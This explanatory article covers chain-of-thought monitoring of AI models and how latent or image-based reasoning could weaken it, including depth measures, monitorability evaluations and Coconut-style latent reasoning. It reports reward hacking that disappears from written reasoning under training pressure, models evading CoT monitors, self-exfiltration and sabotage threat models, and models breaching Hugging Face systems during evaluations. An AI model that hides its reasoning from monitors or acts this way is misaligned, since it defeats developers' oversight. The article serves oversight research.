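# Overseeing AI reasoning when models think in images or latent tokens

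## What monitoring written reasoning is and why it works

Chain-of-thought monitoring means overseeing AI systems by reading the text they write before they answer or act. Most of the strongest language models are now reasoning models, which work through a hard problem in writing, sometimes for many pages, before they give an answer, run a command or edit a file. A monitor, usually a second language model, reads this reasoning and flags signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test or obedience to an instruction planted in a web page. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or have someone look more closely.

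Monitoring written reasoning assumes that a model produces intermediate reasoning and puts it in words, which is no longer always true. Some models draw or edit pictures as intermediate steps. Others pass vectors of numbers from one step to the next and never turn them into text. How much oversight would be lost without the text depends on how much the text was contributing to it.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

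A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are units of text about the size of a short word or, in models that handle pictures, units of image data. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at one position and one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations to general readers as the numbers between the input words and the output words.

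The model uses the final hidden state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, a step called sampling. The chosen token joins the input, and the whole stack runs again to produce the next one. Sampling discards a lot of information, because a hidden state may hold thousands of numbers, while one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. But a person can read the token, unlike the hidden state.

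A model can compute only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass through its layers. Researchers call this limit the model's depth. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains the chain of thought (CoT), which is all the text a model writes before its answer or action, as a way around this limit. The model solves part of a problem, writes down the partial result, and takes that text as input when it continues.

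Text is not the only thing a monitor could look at. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to detect some property, for instance whether the model's answer is a lie. The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state *h* from the middle of the stack and applies the output step that the model normally saves for the last layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling of the vector, W is the matrix that gives each vocabulary token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities roughly indicate which words the hidden state is closest to.

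Researchers often grade probes and other detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.0. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, but a monitor in daily use needs one, and where misbehaviour is rare, even a monitor with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms.

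People in this debate often use the word "neuralese", but they mean different things by it. Hashim uses it loosely, for reasoning that a model does internally in a form that humans cannot reliably understand. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, uses the term more strictly, for reasoning of arbitrary depth in a model's internal vector space. This requires recurrence, meaning that the model feeds its internal vectors back into itself, so a model that only does somewhat more work per token would not qualify. The taxonomy also separates neuralese from encoded reasoning, where the model writes tokens but they carry a meaning the monitor cannot decode. Hiding a second message in text that looks ordinary is called steganography. "Latent reasoning" is a more neutral term for any intermediate reasoning that stays in hidden states and is never output as readable tokens.

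### Why misbehaviour should show up in the text

The standard argument for CoT monitoring comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. The paper gives two reasons, necessity and propensity, to expect written reasoning to reveal what a model is doing.

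Necessity is an argument about architecture. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, and in a transformer information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones. It never moves from a late layer back down to an early one, with a single exception: the sampled token, which leaves at the top and re-enters at the bottom. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation. A task that needs 1,000 steps, each building on the one before, then takes at least ten passes, and the intermediate results have to cross through written tokens at least nine times. Doing many things in parallel within a pass is no help, because the steps have to happen in order. (Real layers do not map onto steps so neatly. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* is one attempt at a formal measure.)

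For a hard enough task, the model needs its chain of thought as working memory. The safety argument also assumes that the worst kinds of misbehaviour are hard. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the most severe risks. For example, sabotage and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control, both require planning ahead and avoiding detection.

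The paper acknowledges gaps in this argument. People may not be able to understand the information in the text, because a model could in principle use words with private meanings. So far, though, models tend to use language in their reasoning much as people do, having learned from vast amounts of human writing before any other training. A harder problem is that even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, only some of that reasoning has to appear. The text could contain the innocent part of a plan while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states. It also remains an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially as people give AI systems more high-stakes work. For example, an agent with the power to approve payments or delete records can do damage in one step.

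Propensity is models' tendency to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Researchers have found lines as blunt as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in the traces of misbehaving models. Training helps explain this bluntness. Older chains of thought came from telling an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, so they were under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as its other output. Developers of reasoning models instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't directly penalise the chain of thought for content that would look bad in an answer.

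A model's tendency to reason in text is less dependable than an architectural limit that forces it to, because training can gradually remove the tendency. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the success of CoT monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from this tendency. The uncertainty matters a good deal for latent reasoning because an architecture that can run long computations without text removes the necessity, so any monitoring that still works depends on the tendency alone.

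### What could spoil it

Korbak and colleagues list several threats to monitoring written reasoning. Latent reasoning is different in kind from the others, most of which concern training.

One way written reasoning can become harder to read is through drift. Most older training methods used data that people had written or rated, which kept models close to ordinary language. Reinforcement learning on outcomes lacks this constraint, so if a clipped or garbled chain of thought earns the same reward as a clear one, the model has no incentive to return to plain English. In earlier experiments with outcome-based rewards, language models did drift away from legible text.

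Developers can also damage the chain of thought by training on it directly. They may want it shorter, tidier or free of offensive content, but rewarding any of these gives the model a reason to write something other than what helps it reach the answer. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the chain of thought was exposed to the reward. Google looked for reward hacking, where a model collects its reward by an unintended shortcut. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by a relative 26% over the run, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that exposure, the rate at which the model mentioned its hacks stayed roughly constant. This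 is only one small run, but the comparison strongly suggests that the pressure on the text caused the change.

The pressure can also be indirect. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change how the reasoning reads. Or a developer may use a monitor to find reward hacks during training, fix the environments that allowed them, and train again. Each round removes the hacks the monitor detected, so after enough rounds the remaining hacks may be those it tends to miss, even though the developer never included the monitor's verdict in the reward.

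A developer could follow every rule about leaving the chain of thought alone and still lose the ability to monitor it by adopting a new architecture. Korbak and colleagues cite research models that reason in a continuous latent space and might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. They ask developers to publish monitorability results in their system cards and to weigh them in decisions about training and deployment, including whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought. They do not call for a ban on such architectures, and they are wary of preserving today's chains of thought in all circumstances, because some forms of training on the reasoning might make models safer.

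### Measuring how much the text helps

The most systematic evidence that reading a model's written reasoning is worthwhile comes from OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's account of the paper, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), defines a model as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can predict whether the model's behaviour has a property the overseer cares about. The property may be a kind of misbehaviour, such as deception, or something harmless, such as relying on a particular hint.

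OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 environments. In an intervention evaluation, the researchers change something in the model's surroundings, such as by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to work out from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. In a process evaluation, the task has only a few valid routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor has to predict a property of the output that the researchers can check reliably, such as whether code cheats its tests.

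The score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also adopts and spells out as the product of two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor catches. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. The score multiplies the two rates so that a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. Such a monitor has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags cases by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that catches 90% of real cases while not flagging 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72.

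*Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the observed model, independent of the monitor's ability, while OpenAI treats it as a property of both the model and the monitor. OpenAI's view better fits how the score is calculated, because a low g-mean² could come from an opaque model or a weak monitor, and only trying better monitors can show which.

OpenAI ran the suite on its own frontier reasoning models, including GPT-5 Thinking, and on three outside models that expose their full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. This is the most important comparison for latent reasoning, because without a chain of thought, a monitor that reads text would be left with roughly just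 the actions and outputs.

When the observed model was OpenAI's o4-mini, increasing a monitor's reasoning effort also improved its performance more if it could see the chain of thought than if it could see only actions and answers. This suggests that the chain of thought contains evidence a monitor can miss on a quick reading.

Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. To see how this interacts with size, OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, trained each on the same reinforcement learning tasks, and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model reasoning at length could roughly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, it used more computing at run time and perhaps gave slightly worse results, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Larger models are probably harder to monitor because they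 do more computation per token, so they can do more of the work before writing anything. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was far from the trend, so the exact shape of the tradeoff is uncertain.

The results were mildly reassuring about drift. Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. OpenAI notes that two runs provide little evidence about much larger ones.

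In another experiment, the researchers asked a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything sketchy, and let the monitor read the model's reasoning about that question. Detection improved, particularly when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's answer to the follow-up, without the reasoning.

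The suite has weaknesses. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a task about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each evaluation tests a single property in an artificial setting, and models may recognise that they are being tested.

### Whether models can control what they write

A monitor that works on a model with no reason to evade it might fail on a model that has one. This is hard to test directly because current models seldom try to deceive a monitor unprompted. In March 2026, OpenAI and outside collaborators ran a simpler test of whether a model can control its chain of thought when asked to.

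The CoT-Control test suite has over 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an established benchmark in science, general knowledge, tool use or programming with one instruction about how the model should write its reasoning. The model might have to avoid an obvious keyword (discussing genetics without the word "chromosome", for instance), write only in lowercase or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

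OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports poor compliance across 13 models, with scores from 0.1% to 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its chain of thought and 61.9% of the time in its final outputs, so it could do what the instructions asked when writing an answer. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Telling them that a monitor was reading raised the scores only slightly. Automated searches for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains mostly failed to carry over to new kinds of instruction.

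Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce it. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open research model, controllability fell more than tenfold over training. That pattern may not be general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can also increase controllability. The March ceiling is also not a reliable guide to every model. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the benchmark existed to measure this, has stronger control over its chain of thought than any current model.

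A model's inability to avoid a word also doesn't show that it can't conceal a plan. Such a model would probably struggle to sustain a deception in its written reasoning, but concealment might not require fine control of wording. If a model can do the incriminating reasoning in its hidden states, it has nothing to disguise in the text, and CoT-Control would not detect that. OpenAI treats the measure as an early warning and does not claim that low controllability guarantees monitorability.

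### A case outside the test suite

Controlled evaluations don't show whether monitoring would catch something serious that nobody had planned for. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, the company's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had CoT monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

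OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current monitoring system, had it been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim deserves some caution because it is a counterfactual from the company whose monitoring had the gap. OpenAI also says that, for its review of the incident, it used hindsight to improve its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) on the specific kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed system shares that tuning, the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour.

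Still, even a well-tuned monitor cannot find a warning that is not in the text. In this case, a frontier model that had not been told to write anything incriminating left readable evidence well before the harm occurred. OpenAI has since required CoT monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation with models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

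### If written reasoning is unfaithful anyway

One might object that losing written reasoning would matter little, because chains of thought are known to be unfaithful. Korbak and colleagues themselves cite several studies showing that these chains represent a model's reasoning incompletely. If the text was never a true record of the computation, then reasoning in vectors or pictures only makes the existing opacity more obvious.

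Faithfulness and monitorability are different demands on a reasoning trace. Faithfulness is how accurately the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well someone can detect a particular property of the model's behaviour from what they are allowed to see, which is a much weaker requirement. For example, a coding agent's trace might give a garbled account of how it found a bug and leave out half the steps, but include one line about editing the tests so that they pass. The trace would be a poor explanation of the agent's work, but that line would be enough for a monitor to detect the cheating.

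Written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is an unfaithful record. In Google's small training run, pressure on the reasoning more than tripled the share of silent hacks, but by the end the text still contained some mention of almost two thirds of the hacks. A developer who discarded those traces as unfaithful would lose most of the available warnings. OpenAI's comparison of monitors also supports this, since monitoring ordinary, incomplete chains of thought worked better than monitoring actions and outputs in nearly every setting.

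The objection does hold against treating a clean trace as a sign that nothing is wrong, which Korbak and colleagues themselves warn against. The cases a monitor misses may not be a random sample, either. OpenAI has found that its newer Astra-class models could evade its CoT monitors in adversarial tests, mostly ones that instructed them to do so. A clean trace is evidence that nothing is wrong only if the model could not have done the harmful part of the task without writing it down, which depends on how much computation the model can do between one written token and the next.

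## How much a model can compute without writing anything down

How much a model can compute between two written tokens depends mainly on its architecture, so researchers can calculate an upper limit without running the model. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind call this limit opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret. They wanted to make precise the argument that hard tasks force a model to think in text.

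Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a concept from computational complexity theory, to measure how much a model can compute without writing anything down. Circuit depth depends only on the function a network computes, not on how its designers divided the network into layers. Counting layers would be simpler, but "layer" has no firm definition. An attention layer does several operations in a row, and the normalisation steps around it may or may not count as separate layers.

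### Circuits and their depth

A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that never form a loop. Each wire carries one number, and each gate applies its operation to the numbers on its incoming wires and outputs the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum. The other applies a function made of smooth (strictly, analytic) pieces to a single number. One such function is ReLU, which is common in neural networks and replaces negative numbers with zero.

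The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. A sum of *n* numbers has depth log₂ *n*, rounded up. Depth therefore measures the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, however much other work happens in parallel. A transformer does a huge amount of arithmetic for each token, nearly all of it in parallel.

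Many different circuits can compute the same function *f*, so the definition takes the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (length of the longest path in C)

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the network's parameter count. Without this restriction, almost any function would look shallow, because a giant lookup table could store the right output for every possible input.

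To turn depth into opaque depth, someone has to mark certain nodes of the circuit as interpretable. For an ordinary language model these are the tokens, including those in the chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues join all the passes that produce a response into one large circuit, in which each sampled token feeds the next pass, and then cut the circuit at the marked nodes. If *f*ᵤ is the function that computes an interpretable node *u* from the interpretable nodes before it, then:

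Opaque serial depth = max over interpretable nodes u of Depth(fᵤ)

A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning has a very large total depth, but its opaque depth is only that of a single pass.

### Calculating an upper bound

Finding the shallowest circuit for a given function is usually intractable. However, any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and a network's code already describes one such circuit. An algorithm can calculate this bound by tracing back from an interpretable node through the operations that produced it, stopping at other interpretable nodes. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the depth of its deepest input. The largest total is the upper bound.

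Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and applies ReLU (depth 1). The four neurons work in parallel, so the layer contributes 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights in parallel (1), sums the four products (2) and applies ReLU (1). The layer contributes 4.
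- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and sums the products (2), which contributes 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Making a network wider adds little depth. If each hidden layer had eight neurons instead of four, the number of weights would rise from 24 to 80, but the two larger sums would each take only one more step, so the bound would be 11.

The same method works on real models. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of four Google open-weight models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked through by hand, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these has depth 169. In the other four, attention covers the whole context of *T* tokens, and each has depth 151 + 2 log₂ *T*, because attention sums over the context twice. Looking up the input vector adds 19, the final normalisation 17 and the output scores 12:

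22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 19 + 17 + 12 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

At the model's maximum context of about 32,000 tokens, log₂ *T* rounds to 15, so the bound is 4,490.

| Model | Layers | Bound as a function of context | Bound at maximum context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
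| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The figure of 4,490 means that at most 4,490 elementary operations can build on one another before the 1B model has to produce a token. There is no known way to convert that figure into a number of thoughts or steps of a plan. It is more useful for comparisons. The 27B model has about 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model but only 2.6 times the depth, and doubling the context adds only 8 to the 1B model's bound. Depth per layer barely changes within this family, so the measure adds little to a layer count unless the design changes.

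Because hand calculations can take hours, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that reads a model's code and returns a bound in seconds. The program misses some shortcuts and overestimates the hand-calculated depths by about 28%, giving 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B. They used it to compare dense models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters had a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones.

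That comparison is weak because the mixture-of-experts design had 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and was evaluated on 512 tokens instead of a full context. Later figures from the same program show the opposite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a bound of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for the dense Gemma 4 31B, both at a context of 256,000 tokens.

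### How depth grows in different architectures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyze designs that nobody has built at scale. They work out how depth grows with the number of layers *L*, the length *D* of the activation vectors and the number of tokens *T*, and give the results in O-notation, which ignores constant factors.

In a standard transformer, the feed-forward part of each layer sums over vectors of length *D*, which takes depth of order log *D*. Attention also sums over up to *T* tokens, which adds log *T*. An opaque path can only go up through the *L* layers before it reaches a token, so its depth is O(L(log T + log D)), which grows only logarithmically as the reasoning gets longer.

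A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one token to the next instead of using attention. An opaque path can therefore go up a layer or across to the next token without passing through the written text. It takes at most *L* steps up and *T* steps across, each of depth log *D*, so its total depth is O((L + T) log D), which grows linearly with the length of the text.

In a continuous latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as its next input, so a computation path can pass through all the layers repeatedly. If nobody can interpret the hidden states, each of the T_cot latent steps adds a full pass, and the depth is O(L · T_cot · (log T + log D)). With 26 layers and 1,000 tokens or latent steps, the longest path crosses about 26,000 layer-sized steps in the latent design, compared with about 1,026 in the recurrent network.

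Latent steps raise the bound substantially even for small models. If a model takes *K* latent steps before writing a token, the opaque path runs through *K* + 1 passes and is roughly *K* + 1 times as long as in a single pass. If Gemma 3 1B could reason this way, two latent steps would give it a bound of 3 × 4,490 = 13,470, which is above the 27B model's 11,662. A hundred latent steps would raise the bound to 453,490, while writing a hundred ordinary tokens would leave it at 4,490.

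Memory can remove any limit expressed in terms of *L*, *T* and *D*. If a model stores activations that people can't interpret, reads them in a later session, works on them further and writes them back, the opaque computation behind each stored item can keep growing. Counting every write to the memory would still give a bound, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to reassure anyone. A memory of readable text doesn't raise the depth.

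### Whether depth limits what models can do

These formulas matter for oversight only if some tasks need depth, and theory suggests that some do. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve certain problems that a computer can solve efficiently. One of these problems is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions under uncertainty. The worst kinds of AI misbehaviour would probably also require long-range planning.

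*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a more direct result. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on the task. If someone replaces a transformer's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on its contents, such as a row of dots, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

The researchers tested the theorem on a problem equivalent to following a dodecahedron through a series of rotations and naming its final orientation. There are 60 possible orientations, so guessing succeeds about 1.7% of the time, and the theorem implies that a model without written steps can do no better on long enough series. Small transformers that wrote down every intermediate orientation solved series of every length up to 128 rotations. With filler in place of the written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5%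 and 1.9%.

Other small models had to answer without writing anything. Those with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. The limit rose steeply with depth and was far higher than the number of layers, probably because a model can combine neighbouring rotations in parallel and then combine the results, much as a circuit can add eight numbers in three steps. So the number of steps in the obvious solution isn't a safe guide to how many steps a model has to write down.

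Open-weight reasoning models also depend heavily on what they write. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered four models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. They still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, with the largest model solving the most, so a single pass is enough for a fair amount of ordinary mathematics.

Filler tokens let a model compute at more positions in parallel, but they don't add depth. They may still help indirectly if spreading one hard step over many positions lets the model finish it in fewer layers.

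The theorem also covers latent reasoning. He and colleagues show that a constant number of latent steps leaves a model below the ceiling. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure adds another pass for each step, because the theorem concerns problems that grow without limit. Any fixed number of steps, even 1,000, is eventually too few for such problems, but 1,000 might be plenty for a problem of realistic size. A fixed number of latent steps is therefore little reassurance for a developer.

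The theorem shows that a model needs the content of the chain to solve these tasks, but the chain doesn't have to be readable, since a private code could serve as well as English.

### A measure that developers can settle before training

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, whoever does the calculation decides which nodes are interpretable. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has developed a version with a fixed rule for this choice, which first appeared on its blog in September 2026. It calls the result NLS depth, for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth. A node counts as natural-language-rooted if it meets three conditions:

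1. Pretraining on material that people understand taught the model to produce this kind of output at this node. Code counts, and so do images.
2. The node's range of outputs has not grown since. Virtually every token it can produce got its meaning from pretraining, apart from a few markers with fixed meanings, such as one that ends a text.
3. Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other type of data. This excludes a model that encodes its hidden states as English words and decodes them again at the next step, because the words would then be only packaging for the hidden states.

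Redwood also says that training must not send gradients, the signals that determine how each weight changes, back through the node. In ordinary models, sampling a token blocks them. If gradients could pass through, training would directly shape the intermediate steps to be useful to the next pass, and the steps could lose whatever meaning they had for people.

The second condition excludes most proposals for reasoning without words. COCONUT, a research model from Meta, passes hidden states from one step to the next instead of tokens. "Abstract" chains of thought use newly invented tokens with no tie to human language. Token superpositions pass on a blend of several word vectors. In each case, NLS depth is the depth of a pass multiplied by the number of reasoning steps, so 1,000 steps of COCONUT would have 1,000 times the depth of one step. Training a model to do several written steps inside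 a single pass doesn't raise NLS depth, because the pass stays the same length.

NLS depth depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and the intended deployment, all of which a developer knows before training begins. Tests of monitorability need a trained model, and by then the developer has spent the money and has a strong reason to use the model.

Redwood also changed the gates. In its circuits a gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. Such a gate can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add them and apply ReLU all at once. Gemma's activations have 16 bits, so two of them fit into one value, and some normalisation can run alongside other work. With these savings, a short-range layer of Gemma 3 1B has depth 73, a long-range layer 79 and the output stage 32:

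22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

This figure is less than half the 4,490 given for the same model. The two figures use different units, so a depth means little without knowing how it was calculated. Redwood suggests that companies with secret architectures report their model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

For a standard transformer with hidden dimension *d* and context length *S*, Redwood gives an approximation:

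NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count. Doubling the hidden dimension would add 4 to the depth of each layer, or about 5%, while doubling the number of layers would double the total depth.

Among open-weight models with a written chain of thought, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth closely followed the number of layers and grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If this pattern holds and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will rise about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Running the same layers twice for each token would double depth at once, so OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's leaves room for a meaningful change.

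Two models were deeper than the trend would suggest. Kimi-K3's extra depth comes from a form of attention that updates a running state, and Redwood considers this depth somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is deep because each of its 61 layers runs two repeated normalisations with a depth of 100 each, which adds 12,200 in total. Each normalisation handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't contain any dangerous reasoning, and Redwood calls this result a flaw in its definition. Leaving the normalisations out shortens the longest path by only 25%, because the next-longest path avoids them.

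### Which steps count as readable

The choice of which nodes count as interpretable can change the result more than any other part of the calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people, or models standing in for them, can answer questions about the computation from the node's content. The other is to ask what training optimised the node to do. A node trained to imitate human writing, with little other pressure, should carry meanings that people share. Where other pressures are stronger, researchers can paraphrase the node's content and check whether the model still performs as well.

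Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat token superpositions as interpretable because the model still works with ordinary tokens and its training has not changed. Redwood treats them as opaque. So if a model blends tokens for 1,000 steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count its depth as one pass, while Redwood would count it as 1,000 passes.

Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, met this problem in a released model. DiffusionGemma does not write from left to right. It starts with a canvas of random tokens and revises the whole canvas repeatedly. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends candidate tokens according to their probability. With 48 revisions and the blended vectors counted as unreadable, its bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. With the vectors counted as readable, the bound is 23,571,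 or 1.1 times. (The model normally stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher figure is about three times too large for typical use.)

To find out which figure was fairer, the researchers limited each vector to either the eight most probable tokens or those with a probability above 3%. Under both limits, DiffusionGemma performed as well as before on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. The tokens above 3% were mostly the final token for that position, a similar one, or one that ended up at a nearby position. Many of the top eight were harder to interpret, because the first often had almost all the probability and the other seven were fairly arbitrary.

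The lower figure looks right for DiffusionGemma as released. But this finding is about one trained model, so developers can't use it in a measure they settle before training. Redwood still classes DiffusionGemma as having high depth and expects this sort of interpretability work to become less effective as models grow. Engels and colleagues themselves warn that a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes could make such vectors much more opaque.

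Even readable steps don't always reveal the reasoning. If a diffusion model's canvas shows the answer 8 in one draft and 7 in the next, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

### What the number leaves out

NLS depth doesn't account for how ordinary post-training changes the text. If reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into private shorthand, the tokens still count as natural-language-rooted and the depth stays the same, so a model can have a low NLS depth even when nobody can follow its reasoning. Redwood deliberately accepted this drawback because a rule that required legible text would be impossible to apply in advance. Such a rule could also push developers to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which might make it less honest.

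Depth also measures only serial computation. A thousand agents that exchange hidden states can do far more unreadable work than one agent, while the longest serial path may grow only a little. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore calls depth an incomplete proxy for communication between agents, and points out that sharing cached activations could allow a worrying amount of communication with only a small increase in depth. For multi-agent systems, Redwood suggests also tracking the total computation that models do together without readable text between them.

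Finally, all these figures are upper bounds, and trained models may use much less depth than they have. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), part of a series of experiments on how training produces particular abilities, asked models to complete a sentence with a person's birth year when finding the year meant first identifying another person. Every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-step version. On the two-step version, most were close to guessing, even though these models can do thousands of operations in sequence before they write anything. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and their advantage mostly vanished with 500 tokens of background text added.

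The rotation problem shows a similar gap. An eight-layer model trained on it followed about 110 rotations without writing anything down. The much larger Qwen3-32B, which was not trained on it, solved 62% of four-rotation problems with its full chain of thought and no more than 3% without it.

A low bound is stronger evidence than a high one because it rules out long hidden computation, however the model is trained, unless the architecture changes. A high bound shows only that the architecture leaves room for it. Redwood recommends measuring no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can do when it must answer without writing any reasoning, either in addition to the bound or in place of it. But testers may miss an ability the model has if they don't try hard enough to elicit it, and heavy fine-tuning may create an ability the model lacked.

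## Reasoning in hidden states instead of words

In a continuous latent chain of thought, a model feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input. The technique became widely known through Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed at Meta and described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

### From question to answer without text

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, give a simple word problem as an example. John writes 20 pages a day, and he wants to write three books of 400 pages each. A model that reasons in writing produces 3 × 400 = 1200, then 1200 / 20 = 60, and then the answer, 60 days. A latent reasoning model works as follows:

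1. The software puts a begin-of-thought marker after the question, and the model processes both in the usual way.
2. At the marker, the last layer produces a hidden state. The software doesn't turn it into word scores or sample a token. It feeds the vector back in as the input at the next position.
3. The model repeats this for *K* steps. At each step it can attend to the question and to all the earlier latent vectors.
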